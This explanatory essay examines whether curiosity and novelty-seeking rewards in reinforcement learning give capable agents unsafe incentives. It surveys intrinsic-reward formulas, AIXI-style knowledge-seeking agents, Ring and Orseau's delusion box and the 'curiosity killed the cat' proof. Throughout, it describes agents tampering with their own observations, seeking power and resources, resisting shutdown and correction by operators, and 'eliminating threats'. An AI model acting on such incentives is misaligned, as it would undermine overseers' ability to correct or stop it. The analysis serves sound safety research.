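# Whether curiosity and novelty-seeking drives give capable agents unsafe incentives

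## Curiosity as a reward, and the ways it might make an agent unsafe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Usually the reward comes from the task, such as points in a game, and researchers call it extrinsic. The agent computes an intrinsic reward from its own experience, for instance from how new or surprising an observation is, regardless of how useful the observation is for the task.

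Designers add intrinsic rewards because many tasks give rewards too rarely for an agent to learn from them. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) used a set of rooms and corridors in the video game Doom, where the agent gets +1 for finding a vest and zero for everything else. From the farthest room, even a perfect player needs about 350 steps. An agent that starts by pressing buttons at random will almost never get the +1, and until it does, training has nothing to reinforce. A small reward for reaching somewhere new gives it something to learn from in the meantime. The idea goes back to around 1990, and Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, defined curiosity as "the desire to improve a predictor of the reactions of an environment".

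An exploration bonus is an intrinsic reward that the designer adds to the extrinsic reward during training, so that the agent maximises the sum. The designer can also leave out the extrinsic reward and train the agent on curiosity alone.

### Five ways to compute the reward

The simplest method counts visits:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

Here $N(s)$ is the number of times the agent has been in state $s$, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor the designer picks. With $\beta = 1$, the first visit to a room gives a bonus of 1, the fourth gives 0.5 and the hundredth gives 0.1. Strehl and Littman proposed a bonus of this form in 2008. It uses a square root because statistical uncertainty about a state and action shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of visits, as Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues explain in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*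 (2016). *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (2023) also describes a simpler variant that gives a bonus of 1 for the first visit and nothing afterwards.

Counting breaks down once the agent sees through a camera, because hardly any two frames match and nearly every count stays at zero. Bellemare and colleagues replace the count with a pseudo-count. They train a model that assigns each image a probability $\rho$, let the model see the image once more, and read off the new probability $\rho'$. The pseudo-count is

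$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

If the probability rises from 10/100 to 11/101, the formula returns 10, the same as an ordinary count. A large rise in probability means the image was unfamiliar.

A prediction-error reward pays the agent for being wrong about what happens next. In the version that Pathak and colleagues use,

$$r^{\text{int}}_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\bigl\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \bigr\rVert^2$$

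where $\phi$ condenses an observation into a short list of features, $\hat\phi$ is the agent's forecast of that list and $\eta$ is again a scaling factor. A door that the agent expected to be locked swings open, and the agent earns a large reward; by the twentieth opening the forecast is right and the reward is close to nothing.

A known weakness of rewarding prediction errors is that the agent may keep watching something unpredictable, such as leaves moving in a breeze or static on a television, because the errors never stop. Schmidhuber saw the problem in 1991 and proposed rewarding improvement in the predictions instead. His later example, in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (2010), is a world of red boxes that hold learnable patterns and blue boxes that hold noise. An agent rewarded for improvement learns to open the next red box and leave the blue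 ones alone.

Random network distillation avoids forecasting the world at all. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, start with a neural network $f$ whose weights are random and never change. A second network $\hat f$ trains on whatever the agent sees and tries to reproduce the first network's output. The reward for an observation $x$ is the remaining gap:

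$$r^{\text{int}}(x) = \bigl\lVert \hat f(x) - f(x) \bigr\rVert^2$$

The outputs of $f$ are arbitrary but fixed for each observation, and the second network predicts them accurately only for observations like those in its training. So the agent gets almost no reward for a corridor it has walked a thousand times and a lot for a room it has just entered.

Information gain measures how far an observation moves the agent's beliefs about which world it is in. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, write it as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of the distance from one probability distribution to another:

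$$r^{\text{int}}_t = \eta\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl[\,p(\theta \mid \text{history}, a_t, s_{t+1}) \,\big\Vert\, p(\theta \mid \text{history})\,\bigr]$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the unknown workings of the world, and the two distributions are the agent's beliefs after and before the observation. Bachman, Sordoni and Trischler (2016) use the game of Twenty Questions as an everyday example in *Towards Information-Seeking Agents*. An answer that rules out half of the equally likely candidates provides one bit of information, so twenty such answers can identify one item out of about a million. By this measure, an agent already certain that a television is showing static gains no information from watching it, because no frame changes the agent's beliefs.

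Empowerment measures how much the agent's actions can influence what it will later observe. In the notation of Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*,

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a_t)} I(S_{t+1}; A_t)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that the action $A_t$ carries about the next sensor reading $S_{t+1}$, and the maximum runs over all the ways in which the agent could choose its actions. If actions have certain outcomes, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states within reach. Take an agent on a grid that can step in four directions or stay put. In the open it can reach five squares, which makes $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits. In a corner it can reach three, or about 1.6 bits. Walled in on all sides, it has zero.

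Empowerment doesn't fit well with the other rewards discussed here. Salge and colleagues write that they did not design it to make agents explore, and that an agent with plenty of control over its environment satisfies the measure even if it knows little about that environment. Much of the argument about danger depends on whether curiosity and empowerment are the same thing.

### Four alleged dangers

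In this literature, an agent "wants" whatever its choices are organised to bring about. A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental incentive is a reason to want something because it helps with a terminal goal. Bostrom (2012) argued that sufficiently intelligent agents with widely different terminal goals would pursue similar intermediate ones, a thesis he called instrumental convergence. Critics of curiosity apply this thesis to an agent whose terminal goal is novelty or knowledge.

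Some researchers expect a curiosity-driven agent to gather resources, because telescopes, laboratories, computing time and money all allow observations it could not otherwise make. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes power-seeking as a tendency to preserve options and acquire resources whatever the goal. Empowerment rewards control itself, so an agent driven by it seeks control as an end rather than as a means to another goal. Salge and colleagues say the same formula applies to money in a bank account, status in a group of chimpanzees and sugar around a bacterium.

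They also expect it to resist interference, especially shutdown, because an agent that has been switched off learns nothing more. Schmidhuber notes that the quantity his ideal agent maximises implicitly includes its remaining lifespan and the possibility of extending it. Salge and colleagues equate zero empowerment with death and find that the measure gives an agent a natural drive to avoid dying. They are interested in animals and robots, and this drive keeps a robot from getting stuck, but it is a liability in a system that its operators may need to stop. Retraining the agent or cutting its network access would also lower the reward it can expect.

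Curiosity can also be dangerous because some exploration is irreversible. A trap is a situation from which the agent cannot return to its earlier one. An ergodic environment has no traps, so the agent can get from any situation to any other. A video game that restarts after every death is ergodic for practical purposes. Burda and colleagues therefore let the intrinsic reward continue past "game over". In their example, Alice attempts a risky manoeuvre to reach what may be a secret room, and if she fails, she only has to replay the dull early part of the game. They recommend this approach for simulated environments, where it makes sense, but a robot that drives down a stairwell to find out what happens cannot start again. The agent cannot know in advance which untried actions lead to traps, and novelty rewards tend to be highest for untried actions.

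Finally, critics fear that a curious agent will disregard people. None of the five formulas has a term for anyone's welfare. Pathak and colleagues sort the contents of the world into things the agent can control, things outside its control that can affect it, and things that do neither, and they want the reward to ignore the last group. This is a sensible way to filter out moving leaves, but it classifies a bystander only by whether the agent can control them or be affected by them. A chess program's reward also leaves out people's welfare, but a chess program has no reason to experiment on people, and an agent rewarded for surprising observations might.

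*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes an objective based on the power of humans, not of the agent. The objective is meant to produce almost the opposite of the behaviors listed above, with an agent that follows orders, accepts correction, avoids irreversible changes, allocates resources fairly and protects people from harm and disempowerment.

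An agent needs foresight and some understanding of its own situation to gather resources or evade shutdown for the sake of later discoveries, but it can fall into a trap through ignorance alone. A small agent in a maze can therefore fully demonstrate the trap problem, but its behavior reveals very little about whether a more capable agent would hoard computing power.

### Goals, aids and training signals

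Whether any of this follows from an intrinsic reward depends on how the reward is used. Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018), in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, observe that researchers have used intrinsic motivations to improve performance on extrinsic rewards, but that the defining feature of these motivations is that they can drive behaviour with no external goal. Curiosity is then a terminal goal, and the purest case is the knowledge-seeking agent, an ideal agent whose only goal is to learn as much as possible about its environment. When curiosity instead supports an extrinsic reward, the designer picks the scaling factor for the curiosity bonus, can lower it as training goes on, and can remove the bonus at the end.

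Information is also useful to agents with no intrinsic reward. A program built to win at Battleship, for example, will search for the ships. Curious behavior alone therefore does not show that an agent has curiosity as a goal. An agent that seeks information for a task has reason to stop once the task no longer requires more.

The signal that trained an agent is also distinct from whatever the trained agent pursues. The agent designed by Pathak and colleagues illustrates this because it has two parts, a generator that computes the curiosity reward and a policy that chooses actions. Training changes the policy's parameters to raise the expected sum of rewards. If the designer then freezes the policy and deploys it without the generator, nothing in the system computes novelty any more, but the policy keeps the dispositions that earned novelty reward during training. These might amount to a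 general pursuit of the unfamiliar. They might equally be a habit of walking down corridors and opening doors, which happened to earn reward in the training maps and would continue in a building where every door is familiar. The policy may also have no real goal.

We can't infer an agent's goals from its reward formula, so we can't conclude from the formula that the agent is dangerous, or that it is safe because the rewards shrink. Ideal agents are an exception, because theorists stipulate that they maximise the stated quantity. An agent that keeps learning after deployment, with its reward generator still running, falls somewhere in between. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that many arguments that artificial agents will seek power rest on a related assumption, that such agents have goals and optimise them, often in the strict sense of maximising expected utility.

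### The two claims, and what could bear on them

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) argues that power-seeking can arise directly from the drive to reduce uncertainty and keep options open. Earlier work had explained it as a means to future reward. The paper studies AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, and a variant that learns instead of planning exhaustively. In its example, an agent chooses between a region with many possible actions and a region with few, where both yield the same short-term reward. An agent motivated only by extrinsic reward might be indifferent, but an agent that seeks empowerment prefers the region with more actions. If the argument is right, removing every extrinsic reason to seek power would not remove the tendency to seek it.

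Their paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. Its example also shows less about curiosity than it may seem to, because an agent rewarded for control prefers more control almost by definition. The contested question is whether wanting to know leads to wanting control, and the paper largely treats the two as one drive, whereas Salge and colleagues keep them separate.

The opposing claim is that these drives fade with experience and stay bounded in practice. In Schmidhuber's original account, a situation yields less reward as the agent's model improves, so the agent becomes "bored" with it and moves on. Designers also set the weight of the bonus, decide when training stops, and choose the sensors. In the linear model of *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), a sensor matrix selects which parts of the future state count towards empowerment, so an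 agent whose sensor registers only its own position gains no empowerment from money unless money helps it move. Defenders of this view can also question the general premise that a wide range of ends share common means, which Gallow examines using decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence*.

A critic can reply that the fading of the novelty reward is itself the problem, because it drives the agent from each familiar place to a new one, and a large enough world always has another. Both sides may agree on how the reward decays in each place and still disagree about how much novelty the agent will seek in total.

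A proof about an ideal agent can establish what follows from wanting only knowledge, but showing whether training produces such an agent takes experiments on trained agents. To be informative, these experiments should compare two agents that differ only in their intrinsic reward, in an environment where an agent can hoard resources, be stopped or make a mistake that restarting cannot undo. Most game environments allow none of these, so good behaviour in them is weak evidence of safety. Testing the claim that curiosity stays bounded requires measuring the curiosity bonus over long training, preferably in environments that keep supplying new things to find, and testing designs that cap or withdraw the bonus. Observations of capable systems are closest to the case that people worry about, but they are the hardest to interpret because a system may seek information to help with its task.

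## Proofs about ideal agents that want only knowledge

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical definition of an agent that can learn to do well in any computable world, though no real computer could run it. AIXI starts with every world that a computer program could simulate and gives each one a weight of $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, so simple worlds count for more. After every observation, it updates these weights by Bayes' rule. It then considers everything that might follow from each possible action and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

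In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) objected that AIXI's need for rewards makes it dependent on a "teacher" who sets its tasks. He replaced the reward with a measure of how much the agent has learned. The resulting knowledge-seeking agent needs no teacher, and its only goal is to explore its world completely. Orseau proved that it is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of horizon functions, which set how much each future step counts. Roughly, the agent eventually acts as well as possible, by its own standard, from whatever situation it has reached. The journal version, *Universal knowledge-seeking agents* (2014), makes the same claim.

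### How the agent measures what it has learned

The simplest version of the agent assumes that its world is deterministic, so that each candidate world predicts exactly one observation after each action. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, which also appeared in 2011, write its utility as

$$u(h) = -\rho(h)$$

where $h$ is the history of everything the agent has done and seen, and $\rho(h)$ is the total starting weight of the worlds that this history has not ruled out. The more candidates the agent eliminates, the higher its utility.

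Suppose there are eight equally likely worlds and two buttons. The first button turns on a light in four of the worlds, so pressing it always leaves half the probability weight. The second turns on a light in only one world, so pressing it has a 7/8 chance of leaving 7/8 of the weight and a 1/8 chance of leaving 1/8, for an average of about 0.78. The agent presses the first button, as a good player of Twenty Questions would.

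Ring and Orseau count this utility only at the moment a fixed number of steps ahead, so the target moves forward as time passes. The agent will accept a period of learning little if it will know more at the end. It also always has a reason to keep running, at least while there is something left to learn.

Orseau's agent also comes in a logarithmic form, the entropy-seeking agent. Its reward for an observation is $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability it had given that observation, so less likely observations bring more reward. This works well in a deterministic world, where the agent can only fail to predict an observation if it doesn't yet know which world it is in, but it goes wrong in a world with real randomness.

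Suppose an entropy-seeking agent is in a room with a coin that it knows to be fair and a sealed box that holds either a 0 or a 1. Each outcome of a toss has probability 1/2, so every toss yields one bit. Opening the box also yields one bit, but only once, because the agent can then predict what it will see. Over a hundred steps, tossing the coin every time yields a hundred bits. If walking to the box takes even one uneventful step, the agent can get at most ninety-nine bits by opening it. So it stays with the coin and never learns what is in the box. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) makes the same point in general terms, that noise distracts the entropy-seeking agent from telling candidate worlds apart.

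Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, designed a successor called KL-KSA, short for Kullback–Leibler knowledge-seeking agent. Its utility is information gain, the quantity that VIME uses as an exploration bonus, except that here it is the whole of the agent's goal. Biehl and colleagues trace the idea back to work by Storck and others in 1995. It cures the attraction to noise because an agent's uncertainty about its next observation has two sources, as *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) explains. The agent may not know which world it is in, and the world itself may be noisy. For the expected payment this gives

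$$\text{expected information gain} = H(\text{agent's forecast}) - \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h)\, H(\text{forecast of world } \nu)$$

where $w(\nu \mid h)$ is the agent's belief, after history $h$, that it is in world $\nu$, and $H$ is entropy, the average surprise in bits. The entropy-seeking agent collects the whole first term. KL-KSA subtracts the part that would remain even if it knew exactly which world it was in.

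| Observation | Entropy-seeking agent expects | KL-KSA expects |
|---|---|---|
| Toss of a coin that the agent knows to be fair | 1 bit, every time | 0 bits |
| First look into the sealed box | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Second look into the box | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| First toss of a coin that is either fair or two-headed, with equal odds | 0.81 bits | 0.31 bits |

The last row shows that KL-KSA doesn't ignore random processes altogether. It will toss a suspicious coin for a while because it can learn from the results which kind of coin it has. But it can expect to gain at most one bit in total, because one bit would settle the question. Orseau and colleagues prove that KL-KSA does not treat noise as information, and it behaved as they expected in toy experiments.

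An ideal agent that wants only knowledge also provably learns to predict the results of actions it does not take. The intuition is that an agent still unsure what an action would do could expect to learn something by trying it, and so would keep investigating. A reward maximiser doesn't have this reason to keep exploring, so it can settle on a decent routine and never find out what other actions would have led to.

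### The delusion box

An agent that is good at getting what it wants may find that the easiest way is to tamper with its own senses. Ring and Orseau model this with a "delusion box" that sits between the agent's sensors and an inner environment, where everything of interest happens. One part of each action acts on the inner environment, and the other gives the box a program to run, which can rewrite the agent's next observation in any way. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. The agent doesn't initially know about the second part of its actions, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to believe, with some probability $P$, that such a box exists.

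A reward-seeking agent like AIXI programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. If it uses the box, it can expect at least $P$ per step. If it doesn't, then even on the most generous assumptions it can expect at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward it would earn honestly in a world with a box. Using the box is better once

$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that earns half the maximum by honest work will switch by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. One that earns 90 percent of the maximum will switch later, when it is about 91 percent sure.

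The goal-seeking agent gets a single reward when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the reward. Suppose it would take ten actions to reach the goal honestly, but three observations would be enough to make the goal look reached. If $P$ is the probability that the box exists, the honest route is worth $2^{-10}$ and the fake one more than $P \times 2^{-3}$. The agent will therefore try the box once $P$ exceeds 1/128, even if the box very probably doesn't exist, because it could save so much time.

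A prediction-seeking agent earns 1 each time it guesses its next observation correctly. It makes fewer mistakes learning that it has a box than learning how the complicated world behind it works, and once it believes the box exists, it uses the box to feed itself a sequence it can predict. This agent and the goal-seeker both stop observing the real world, whereas the reward-seeker only has to overwrite the part of its input that carries the reward and can keep observing everything else.

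The trick fails for the knowledge-seeking agent. It already knows what program it loaded into the box, so it can predict the output, and an observation it could predict rules out no candidate worlds. The most it can learn while using the box is that it lives in one of the worlds that have such a box. To find out which one, it has to let the real observations through. Orseau put it more simply in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. He said an agent can fake rewards but not knowledge, because it would already know anything it planted for itself to discover. He suspected, but was not sure, that knowledge-seeking may be the only non-trivial utility function with this property.

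Ring and Orseau's claim, their Statement 4, is narrower than this suggests. They say that the agent will not *consistently* use the box, so it may still try the box to see how it works. The statement also concerns an optimal version of the agent that forecasts with full knowledge of the true environment. They say only that they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They are open about their standard of rigour, calling their results "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs, though they give proofs where they could.

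The 2011 agent could still delude itself with noise. Orseau conceded in the interview that it might stare at a detuned television forever, and that one could well call this self-delusion. KL-KSA does not have this flaw, and the argument about the box seems to apply to it too, because output that the agent programmed itself would not change its beliefs.

The argument depends on the agent being ideal. An agent with unlimited computing power learns nothing by running a program it has already read, but the result can surprise a limited one. A limited agent could run a calculation too long to predict, or generate a million random puzzles and solve them, and score novelty without observing the outside world. An agent that could erase what it knew and discover it again could also raise a score that rewards each new discovery, without any net gain in knowledge. This problem doesn't arise in Ring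 and Orseau's argument, because the box can rewrite only the next observation, not the record of earlier ones. Orseau told MIRI about separate work on agents whose memory the environment can read and write, and said it appears difficult in general for an agent to notice changes to its memory.

### When the environment can rewrite the agent

So far the agents have nothing to lose by using the box, because nothing can happen to them. Ring and Orseau next put the agent's code inside the environment, where both the agent and the environment can change it. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs whatever code is there. An agent can now "die", meaning that a different program replaces its own.

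For comparison, they define a survival agent, which earns 1 for every step on which its original code is intact and has no other goal. It is less harmless and less capable than it may sound. It explores a little, because knowing the world helps it stay out of danger, but it can also give up exploring for good. In their example, the environment deletes the agent's program for one step every time it takes a certain action. The survival agent learns never to take that action again, so if the action later becomes safe, or even useful, it will never find out.

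Ring and Orseau argue that the reward-seeking agent becomes this survival agent in a special case, where the only program that can replace its code is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and always shows itself a reward of zero. While its code is intact, the reward-seeker can program the box to show it the maximum reward, and once the code is replaced it gets none. Whatever maximises its reward therefore also maximises its chance of keeping its code intact. The designers' intended task no longer affects what the agent does.

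The goal-seeking agent has a harder choice, because faking its observations stops it from seeing threats. Ring and Orseau think it may first look for a safe state in which to use the box undisturbed, and suggest it could get there by hiding, negotiating with the environment or eliminating threats. They mention these options only in passing, and both the agent and its world are abstract. If the environment contains people who might switch the agent off, eliminating threats is the danger that critics of such agents have in mind.

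The knowledge-seeking agent also tries to survive, but Ring and Orseau argue that it cannot be reduced to a survival agent (Statement 7). They use a simpler stand-in that earns 1 whenever its input differs from what it predicted. If something replaces the stand-in's code, it receives only predictable zeros and earns nothing, so it needs its code to be surprised. But an agent that hid in a safe, empty place would keep its code forever and soon find nothing to surprise it. So the knowledge-seeker has to go out into the world, whereas the reward-seeker can stay with its box. Ring and Orseau say that the threat of death makes the knowledge-seeker "somewhat more timorous", but that it otherwise behaves as before.

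Ring and Orseau argue that survival is not a knowledge-seeker's only concern, but they say outright that it must still prevent the environment from modifying it, so that it can keep choosing its actions intelligently. In their model the environment is everything outside the agent, so the model does not distinguish an attacker who corrupts the agent's code from an engineer who corrects it. Their argument therefore implies that a pure knowledge-seeker has an instrumental incentive to resist correction. This incentive is weaker than a survival agent's only in that the knowledge-seeker would trade some of its own safety for a sufficiently interesting experiment, which does not help an operator who wants to change its code.

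It is unclear which agent would be worse for the people around it. The reward-seeker with a box wants only to be left alone, but it wants this for as far ahead as it can plan. The knowledge-seeker has less at stake in any single threat, but much more in the rest of the world.

### Traps and death

Orseau and colleagues prove that KL-KSA "avoids taking actions leading to inescapable traps". The agent values information gain, which means learning which world it is in. It could learn nothing about that from a hole where it would see the same thing forever whatever it did, and once inside it could no longer learn anything elsewhere. If knowledge just meant being able to predict the future, the agent could jump into such a hole, because its predictions would at once be perfect. Orseau raised this case in the interview and said that he and his co-authors had shown that the agent gives no value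 to such actions.

This applies when the agent knows that an action leads to a trap. If it only suspects a trap, it can learn something by taking the action. Suppose an agent can gain five bits of information from safe experiments, and can also pull a lever that is equally likely to do nothing or to lock it up forever. Pulling the lever gives it one bit in either case, because it learns what the lever does. If it pulls the lever first, it gets that bit and has an even chance of collecting the other five, for an expected total of 3.5. If it never pulls the lever, it gets five, and if it pulls it after finishing the safe experiments, it gets six. An agent with enough time would therefore leave the lever alone while it had better things to study, and then pull it. If the supply of safe experiments were endless, it might never pull the lever, but its goal doesn't rule out doing so.

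These proofs also define a trap only by what the agent itself can no longer do, so proving that an agent will keep its own options open doesn't ensure that it will keep anyone else's open. Draining a lake to look at the bottom is irreversible for everyone who depended on the lake, but it isn't a trap by this definition, because the agent can leave and carry on.

Work on AIXI treats death more carefully. The probabilities AIXI assigns to all the possible next observations can add up to less than 1, which makes its forecast a semimeasure. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose interpreting the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the chance that it will die, meaning that it sees nothing more and takes no more actions. They prove that, for an agent maximising expected reward, dying is equivalent to entering a state that it can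 never leave and where its reward is always zero.

Whether the agent avoids or seeks death depends on whether its rewards are above or below zero. Martin and colleagues first consider an agent that knows its environment exactly. It avoids certain death if its rewards are never negative and it has a better option, but it seeks death if its rewards are all negative, because death gives zero reward, which is then the best outcome available. In ordinary reinforcement learning, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which policy is best. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the effect as a tripwire, so that an agent that became too capable would destroy itself, though they admit that a suicidal agent would also be a safety risk.

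Their theorems concern reward maximisers, but the same reasoning can be applied to knowledge-seekers, with death scored as zero. Information gain is never negative, so KL-KSA would count death as the worst outcome and avoid it whenever it expected to learn anything more. Ring and Orseau's formula $-\rho(h)$ is always negative, so read literally it would produce an agent that wants to die. Adding 1 to the formula would produce an agent that wants to live, without changing how much it wants to know. Ring and Orseau don't model death this way, and they say that their utilities run from 0 to 1, so they surely mean the second agent. But a theorist still has to decide what value to give death before inferring a drive for self-preservation from a desire for knowledge.

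Martin and colleagues prove that as AIXI goes on surviving, its estimate of its chance of death on the path it actually takes goes to zero, regardless of the true risk. This happens because AIXI doesn't know how dangerous its world is and can learn only from the occasions on which it survived. Suppose an agent starts out giving even odds to a safe world and to one that kills it with 10 percent probability at each step. The dangerous world would let it survive ten steps only about 35 percent of the time, so if it does survive them, its belief in that world falls to 26 percent. After fifty steps, that belief is down to half a percent. A surviving agent reaches these figures even if the dangerous world is the real one, because no agent can learn from its own death. An agent that avoids a risk, by contrast, can go on believing forever that it is deadly. Surviving risks therefore makes an agent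 more willing to take them, and an agent that takes risks to gain information would be more exposed to this effect than one that doesn't.

How far these results can be relied on depends on whether the shortfall should be read as death, which is disputed. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI to a wide class of utility functions, including those of Orseau's agents, and say they know of no strong arguments that the shortfall tends to match a real chance of death. It may only mean that some hypotheses have stopped making predictions. They suggest treating it as ignorance and study a rule that assumes the worst about whatever the forecast leaves open.

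They give an example in which the choice of reading matters. One action is safe and always gives a reward of 1. Another gives 2 but ends the sequence with probability 1/2. Each step counts half as much as the one before. If the end is read as death, the safe action has a total value of 1 and the risky one only 2/3. If it is read as ignorance, the worst the agent can assume is that it will keep receiving 1 at every step, because this world has no lower reward. The risky action then has a value of 4/3, so the agent should take it. The agent's goal and forecasts are the same in both cases, so whether it should take a mortal risk depends only on how a theorist interprets a gap in the probabilities.

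Curiosity can run into the same kind of problem. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* describes a case where a knowledge-seeking agent that doesn't correct for the shortfall may fail to seek knowledge, even though one of its actions would let it distinguish between the candidate worlds.

### Whether such an agent would suit general intelligence

Ring and Orseau conclude by tentatively recommending the knowledge-seeker as the most suitable design for a general intelligence. They recommend it because it is the only one of their four agents that stays interested in the real world when it can deceive itself.

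That is a real advantage, because people who build reinforcement learning systems have to worry about agents that find a shortcut to the reward. Ring and Orseau give the example of a robot that is rewarded for moving forward while avoiding obstacles and learns to drive in circles. The worry gets more serious as agents become more capable. Wyeth and Hutter write that AIXI's drive to maximise its rewards would arguably lead it to seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose to give it, and they offer this as a reason to study agents with other goals. If knowledge really can't be faked, a pure knowledge-seeker has no reason to seize control of the channel that delivers its reward.

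An agent that doesn't deceive itself can still harm people. Ring and Orseau judge their agents by whether each one does what its utility function was meant to make it do. The knowledge-seeker passes because it was meant to learn about its world and it does so. The model contains no people, only an environment that returns observations and may rewrite the agent's code, so the test can't detect harm to anyone. A person in that environment would matter to the agent as something to learn about or as something that might interfere. Ring and Orseau say approvingly that the agent "is interested in every part of its environment", but people in that environment would have little reason to find this reassuring. Their arguments don't settle whether the agent's interest would extend to gathering resources.

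Martin and colleagues warn that their agents are incomputable and that the computable agents people build may behave differently. The proof that KL-KSA ignores noise therefore doesn't guarantee that a real agent will, because a real agent only approximates the calculation the proof depends on. For the same reason, the argument that a knowledge-seeker would guard its own code doesn't show that a game-playing program with a novelty bonus will do so.

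A knowledge-seeker needs no teacher. Orseau saw this as the agent's main attraction, but it may also be the biggest practical objection to the design, because a teacher would have no means of controlling the agent. People who wanted it to cure a disease would have to hope that finding the cure was the most informative thing it could work on. They could add a reward for the task and keep curiosity as an exploration bonus, but the agent's utility would then again include a quantity that the delusion box can fake.

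## The proof that exploring everything ends in destruction or incapacity

An agent's chance of falling into a trap it doesn't know about depends on how thoroughly it explores. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents that explore enough to be sure of eventually acting as well as possible, whatever world they are in. They proved that unless its world offers nearly perfect rewards forever, such an agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", which means roughly that it can no longer get itself destroyed.

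The agents in this proof pursue ordinary extrinsic reward. They explore because they might otherwise miss something better, so the "curiosity" in the title is a by-product of a very demanding standard of performance.

### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

Let $V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$ be the value that an agent with policy $\pi$ can expect in world $\nu$ after the history $h_{<t}$. It is an average of future rewards in which later ones count for less. Rewards run from 0 to 1 and so does the value, so a steady reward of 0.5 has a value of 0.5. $V^*_\nu(h_{<t})$ is the highest value that any policy could achieve from the same point. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two versions of asymptotic optimality. The strong version requires the gap between the two values to vanish with probability 1, in every world of a given class:

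$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

The weak version requires only that the average gap vanishes:

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\bigl[V^*_\nu(h_{<k}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<k})\bigr] \to 0$$

An agent that blunders at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on never stops blundering, so it fails the strong version. It can still meet the weak version, because it blunders only 20 times in the first million steps.

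Cohen and colleagues consider every world whose probabilities a computer could calculate. The rules of these worlds may change over time, and the worlds never restart. In one example, the agent gets no observations and receives reward only if it correctly outputs "prime" or "composite" for the number of the current step.

Both versions compare the agent with the best policy available from its current situation. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 0.9 at every step, another gives none, and the agent can't switch after its first pull. If it pulls the second lever, no policy could do better from there, so the gap is zero and the agent counts as optimal. Regret is stricter because it compares the agent's total reward with the most it could have received from the beginning. This agent's regret is 900 after 1,000 steps.

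Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, had already pointed out that asymptotic optimality gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps and even requires it to explore all of them, because they might contain hidden rewards. Aslanides (2017), in *AIXIjs*, concluded that we should take asymptotic optimality "with a grain of salt". Cohen and colleagues instead think that because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker standard than low regret, it is more significant that even this standard leads to an agent's destruction or incapacity.

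### Why the agent has to try everything

The proof rests on what Cohen and colleagues call the Try Everything lemma. The lemma states that if a situation keeps coming up and a computer program could recognise it, then a strongly asymptotically optimal agent in that situation will carry out every computable plan of a fixed length infinitely many times.

Suppose an agent passes a pond every day. It has drunk from the pond three times without benefit, and it never drinks again. Now imagine a second world that matches the real one until the fourth drink, after which every reward is the maximum forever. An agent that never takes a fourth drink sees the same things in both worlds, so it acts the same in both. In the second world, it gets less than the value of 1 that it could get by drinking, so it isn't asymptotically optimal there. The guarantee of asymptotic optimality covers every computable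 world, including that one, so an agent that satisfies it has to take the fourth drink. The same argument applies after any number of drinks, because the agent can never rule out that one more will lead to maximal reward forever.

If a plan has several steps and the agent keeps carrying out all but the last, it is repeatedly one step away from a possible paradise, so the argument about the pond applies to that last step.

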